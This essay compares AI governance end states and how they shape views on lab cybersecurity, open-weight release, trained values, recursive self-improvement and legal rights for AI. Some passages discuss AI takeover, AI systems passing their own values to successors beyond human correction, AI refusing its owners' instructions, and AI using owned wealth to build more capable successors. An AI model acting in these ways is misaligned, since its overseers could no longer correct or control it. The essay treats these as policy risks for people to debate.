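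The value of an American lead over China depends on the kind of world people want to keep or create. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) report by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, compares nine broad plans for getting through the arrival of powerful AI. A larger American lead looks less valuable in plans that try to preserve an international balance of power, but better cybersecurity at AI companies is desirable in almost all nine plans.

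Supporters of all three end states have reasons to want that cybersecurity. A stolen model could help a country cross a lasting limit or end a long reflection, and a company racing to build better models doesn't want rivals to copy them for free. But MIRI's team points out that Threat of Sabotage works only if companies are secure enough to keep out terrorists, yet open enough for rival countries to see and disrupt their work. A government that relied on such threats might therefore want slightly worse security than a government pursuing the same end state with a different plan.

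*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* similarly finds that technology that helps people coordinate is valuable in nearly every positive vision. People who want abundance could use it to bargain, and separate communities could use it to live alongside one another. It could also help a small group plan to seize power, so support for the technology probably depends on who gets it first.

#### Publishing models

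Open-weight release means publishing the numbers that determine how an AI model behaves, so that anyone with suitable computers can run and modify it. Supporters of competition have reason to want this, because small companies can build on the model without paying a rival. Supporters of a lasting limit can allow the release of models below the limit, but releasing models above it would make the limit almost impossible to enforce. During a long reflection, people would have to withhold any model that could let one group make an irreversible decision for everyone else.

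Disagreement about how easy it is to defend against misuse may matter more than these differences. MIRI's team expects the release of highly capable models to greatly increase the danger from malicious users, and thinks biological weapons are much easier to make than to defend against. Someone who wants rapid development but shares that forecast should also oppose publishing a model that could help make such weapons. If the team is wrong about defence, a supporter of the long reflection might accept some releases that the team would reject.

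People can also fear misuse without opposing publication in general. According to Willison, Anthropic has called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (training one model on another's answers), but says it has never advocated banning open-weight models.

### Commitments that are hard to reverse

A developer can't postpone every decision about an AI system's values, because any training that makes a model useful also favours some ways of behaving over others. The three end states suggest different priorities. A supporter of a lasting limit wants AI systems that won't help anyone exceed it, even when their owners tell them to. A supporter of the long reflection wants systems that let people correct them, since the original instructions may turn out to be wrong. Under competition, companies would offer systems with different values and customers would choose between them, within legal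 limits.

These priorities can conflict. If an AI system accepts every correction from its owner, a dictator who owns it can make it help him, but if it refuses whenever it thinks its owner is wrong, people may be unable to fix its mistakes. Byrnes's *Four visions of Transformative AI success* distinguishes AI helpers from autonomous AI. Someone who wants permanent helpers will give more weight to obedience, while someone who expects AI to act independently will care more about whether it has good values of its own.

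In another possible end state, AI works out what people would want after careful thought and then brings it about. A developer who wanted this might train AI to look beyond people's stated wishes. People who think nobody has the right to impose values on others would object to giving one AI system that authority, however wise it was. They might still accept the result if people freely chose it.

Most of these choices are easier to reverse today than they may be later. If developers had a 30 per cent chance of correcting a model's mistaken value in each new generation, the mistake would have about a 17 per cent chance of surviving five generations. If AI systems trained their successors and passed on their own values, the chance of correcting it might fall to 2 per cent a generation, and the mistake would then have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving five generations.

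This gives people who want different end states a shared reason to keep humans involved when AI develops new AI. In November, Amodei proposed speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without people. ControlAI's plan goes further and would ban AI systems that improve other AI systems. Someone who wants rapid development could accept Amodei's limits if she thought mistakes would otherwise become permanent, but she would want to remove them once the process was safe.

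Legal rights for AI could be even harder to withdraw than trained values. Suppose a legislature is deciding whether AI systems may own property. A supporter of rapid development might favor ownership because it would help AI systems trade and pay compensation when they cause harm. A supporter of the long reflection would worry that AI systems might own much of the economy before people had decided whether they should. Someone who wants a lasting limit would worry that AI systems could use their money to develop more capable successors.

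The legislature could sometimes avoid choosing between these views by granting a narrower right. If there were evidence that some AI systems can suffer, it could forbid cruelty to them and review the law every five years, without giving them property, votes or control over their successors. But someone who hopes for a permanent bargain between humans and superintelligent AI wouldn't be satisfied with this compromise, and might want to give AI enforceable rights early so that both sides had something to lose by breaking the bargain.

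Postponing a permanent decision also doesn't suit every end state. A supporter of a lasting limit may think a rule that future governments can repeal provides too little protection. A supporter of the long reflection would usually see the possibility of repeal as an advantage. They could disagree even with the same forecasts, because one wants to rule out superintelligence and the other wants to leave the decision to later generations.

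### When people share an end state and still disagree

Delaney and colleagues trace many differences between their nine plans to uncertainty about facts, such as how fast AI will progress and how much it will change relations between countries. People who answer these questions differently prefer different plans, and therefore different policies. But all nine plans are meant to prevent the same three disasters: AI taking control, war, and a small group gaining too much power. The comparison therefore can't show how much people would disagree if their goals differed more.

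Facts can still change the choice of plan. Depending on the facts, someone who wants a safe world with many ways of life, in which people can correct their mistakes, could support cooperative development, in which governments regulate AI and give trustworthy developers an advantage. She could instead want the United States and its allies to speed up their own project to gain a strategic advantage, or support a global moratorium.

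Her end state can support different policies, depending on how hard alignment is and how soon powerful AI arrives. If alignment is fairly easy and powerful AI is decades away, cooperative development is probably her best choice, because it concentrates less power than the allied project and there would be time to improve the rules. If alignment is easy but powerful AI is only a few years away, ordinary regulation may be too slow, so trying to gain a lead looks more attractive. If alignment is very hard and there is little time, winning the race would be useless because nobody could control the result, and she would have the strongest reason to support a moratorium.

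A policymaker has to ask how easily governments could change plans if her forecast turned out to be wrong. They could gradually tighten cooperative rules until the rules amounted to a moratorium. But a country that had spent years racing its rivals would find it hard to persuade them that it now wanted to cooperate. If chips kept improving during a moratorium on AI research, AI might advance very suddenly after countries lifted it.

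The Centre for Future Generations recommends that Europe adopt policies intended to protect prosperity and democratic values whichever AI future unfolds, including international partnerships to use AI for climate, health and agriculture. These policies are meant to suit many forecasts, but they wouldn't necessarily suit many end states, because someone who didn't share the centre's values would have less reason to adopt them even if they worked as intended.

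Mowshowitz and Amodei disagree mainly about risk. Both support developing the tools to control the pace of AI, but Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". He therefore thinks that encouraging rivals to be safer does not justify the company's competing to build superintelligence. Amodei thinks careful developers can make the risks very small. His opposition to stopping depends partly on this forecast, since he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

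Views about the future often accompany views about risk, which makes the two hard to separate. Oldenburg and Papyshev compare documents by MIRI, Andreessen and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a group that studies AI's present harms. MIRI expects uncontrolled superintelligence to kill everyone and wants an international halt, while Andreessen expects technology to bring abundance and wants it to advance freely. If he accepted MIRI's forecast, his hope for abundance would give him a reason to support a halt.

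Better forecasts would do less to settle a disagreement with DAIR. DAIR wants technology to serve marginalised communities and thinks people should be able to refuse harmful systems even when developers know how to build them. Suppose a surveillance system would reduce crime by 10 per cent but give the police much more power over poor neighbourhoods. DAIR and a supporter of rapid development could agree on these effects and still disagree about whether a city should use the system.
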